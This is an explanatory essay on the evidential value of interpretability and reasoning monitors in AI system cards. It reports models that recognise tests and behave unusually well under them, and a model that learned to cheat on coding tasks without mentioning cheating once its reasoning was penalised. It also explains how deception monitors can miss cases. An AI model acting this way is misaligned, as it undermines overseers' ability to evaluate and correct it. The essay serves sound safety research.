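Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, claims that the model was substantially safer than its predecessors. A large part of the evidence was the model's low rates of bad behaviour in tests. But in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic therefore had to consider whether it had made the model better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

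Its researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's internal states at different stages of its later training. Some of the features that had strengthened seemed to respond to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then reran the tests with internal states of this kind suppressed. If the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse.

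In some of the tests it did, so recognition of tests had probably contributed to the good results. This counts against the simplest reading of the behavioural evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested made its findings harder to interpret, and said that test scenarios urgently needed to become more realistic. It still judged the model to be an improvement in safety overall.

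By the standards set out earlier for claims about internal states, this is better evidence than a feature with a suggestive name, because the researchers changed the states and measured what happened. Its strength depends on what else the suppression did. A state that responds to suspicious content may help the model recognise both tests and fraudulent requests, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse because it fails to detect the fraud. Where suppression made no difference, either recognising the test didn't matter or the model also recognised it through states the researchers had missed. They can narrow down the explanations by suppressing unrelated directions equally strongly and by checking whether the model still detects fraud in ordinary conversations.

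"Suppressing these states increased bad behaviour in some tests" describes an experiment that other researchers could repeat if they had the model. "The model knows when it is being tested" is a broader claim, because it attributes a general ability to the model and implies that researchers have found the state responsible. "The model is safe even when it doesn't know that it is being tested" goes further still. Suppressing some of the states involved in one set of tests can't establish that, though a summary of the card could easily suggest that it did.

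Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model, and readers of the card should treat Apollo's contribution as an absence of evidence rather than a pass.

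### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers also monitor the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than activations, and it sometimes contains explicit bad intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning of another during training. The monitor detected many cases in which the model being trained planned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

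System cards use such monitors to support claims about honesty. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor found signs of deception in 2.1% of the answers GPT-5 gave after reasoning, compared with 4.8% for o3, an earlier model. The comparison is fair only if the monitor is about equally good at catching deception in both models.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring. Such a decline affects every comparison between an older and a newer model. Suppose an old model deceives in 2% of its answers and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 1.8% of all answers. If a new model deceives in 4% and the monitor catches only 45% of those cases, it still flags 1.8%. If the developer reported only the flagged share, readers would see no change, although deception had doubled. Developers therefore need to publish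 how often the monitor catches known cases of deception, measured separately for each model.

Researchers can partly check a model's written reasoning against its internal states, and vice versa. If the reasoning doesn't mention a test but the activations contain a state that has been linked to recognising tests, researchers have reason to investigate. But both methods may fail together, because a model that has learned not to write down a plan may also represent it in a form that existing probes weren't trained to find.

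### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Developers have a good argument for using internal evidence alongside behavioural tests. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem, and realistic tests are hard to build for situations that have never occurred. A model's internal states can reveal that it has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention this. There is also experimental support for suppressing that recognition. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write code in one style when it classified its situation as a test and in another style otherwise. Changing its activations in a direction associated with real use made it behave during tests much more as it did outside them. The researchers knew what the right result was because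 they had created the difference themselves.

Developers lack that knowledge when they study a new model before release, and critics focus on this gap. Korznikov and colleagues' results with random baselines are one reason for doubt. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and they gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Failing to find a state for deception is especially weak evidence that a model has none, because the state may exist in a form that the method can't detect. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal methods nor tests of behaviour will give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He still wants developers to use internal methods as one safeguard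 among several.

The two sides disagree more about what this evidence can justify than about whether to collect it. It is most useful when it counts against release. If suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested makes it behave much worse, the developer has a reason to delay, even without being sure what the suppressed states represent, because delaying by mistake usually does less harm than releasing a model that behaves well only in tests. To argue for release with the same methods, the developer would also have to show that the methods can find the states that matter, for example by testing them on models with deliberately hidden faults, and that they work about as well on the new model.

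Outsiders also need a way to dispute the result. Anna can dispute a statement about her debt because she has the receipt, but someone who doubts a claim in a system card usually has neither the model's weights nor the full set of tests. The company chose the features to study, ran the experiments and decided what to publish, and it earns money from the release. If independent researchers had the weights and tests before release, and permission to publish, they could repeat the suppression experiment and report any result that differs from the company's.
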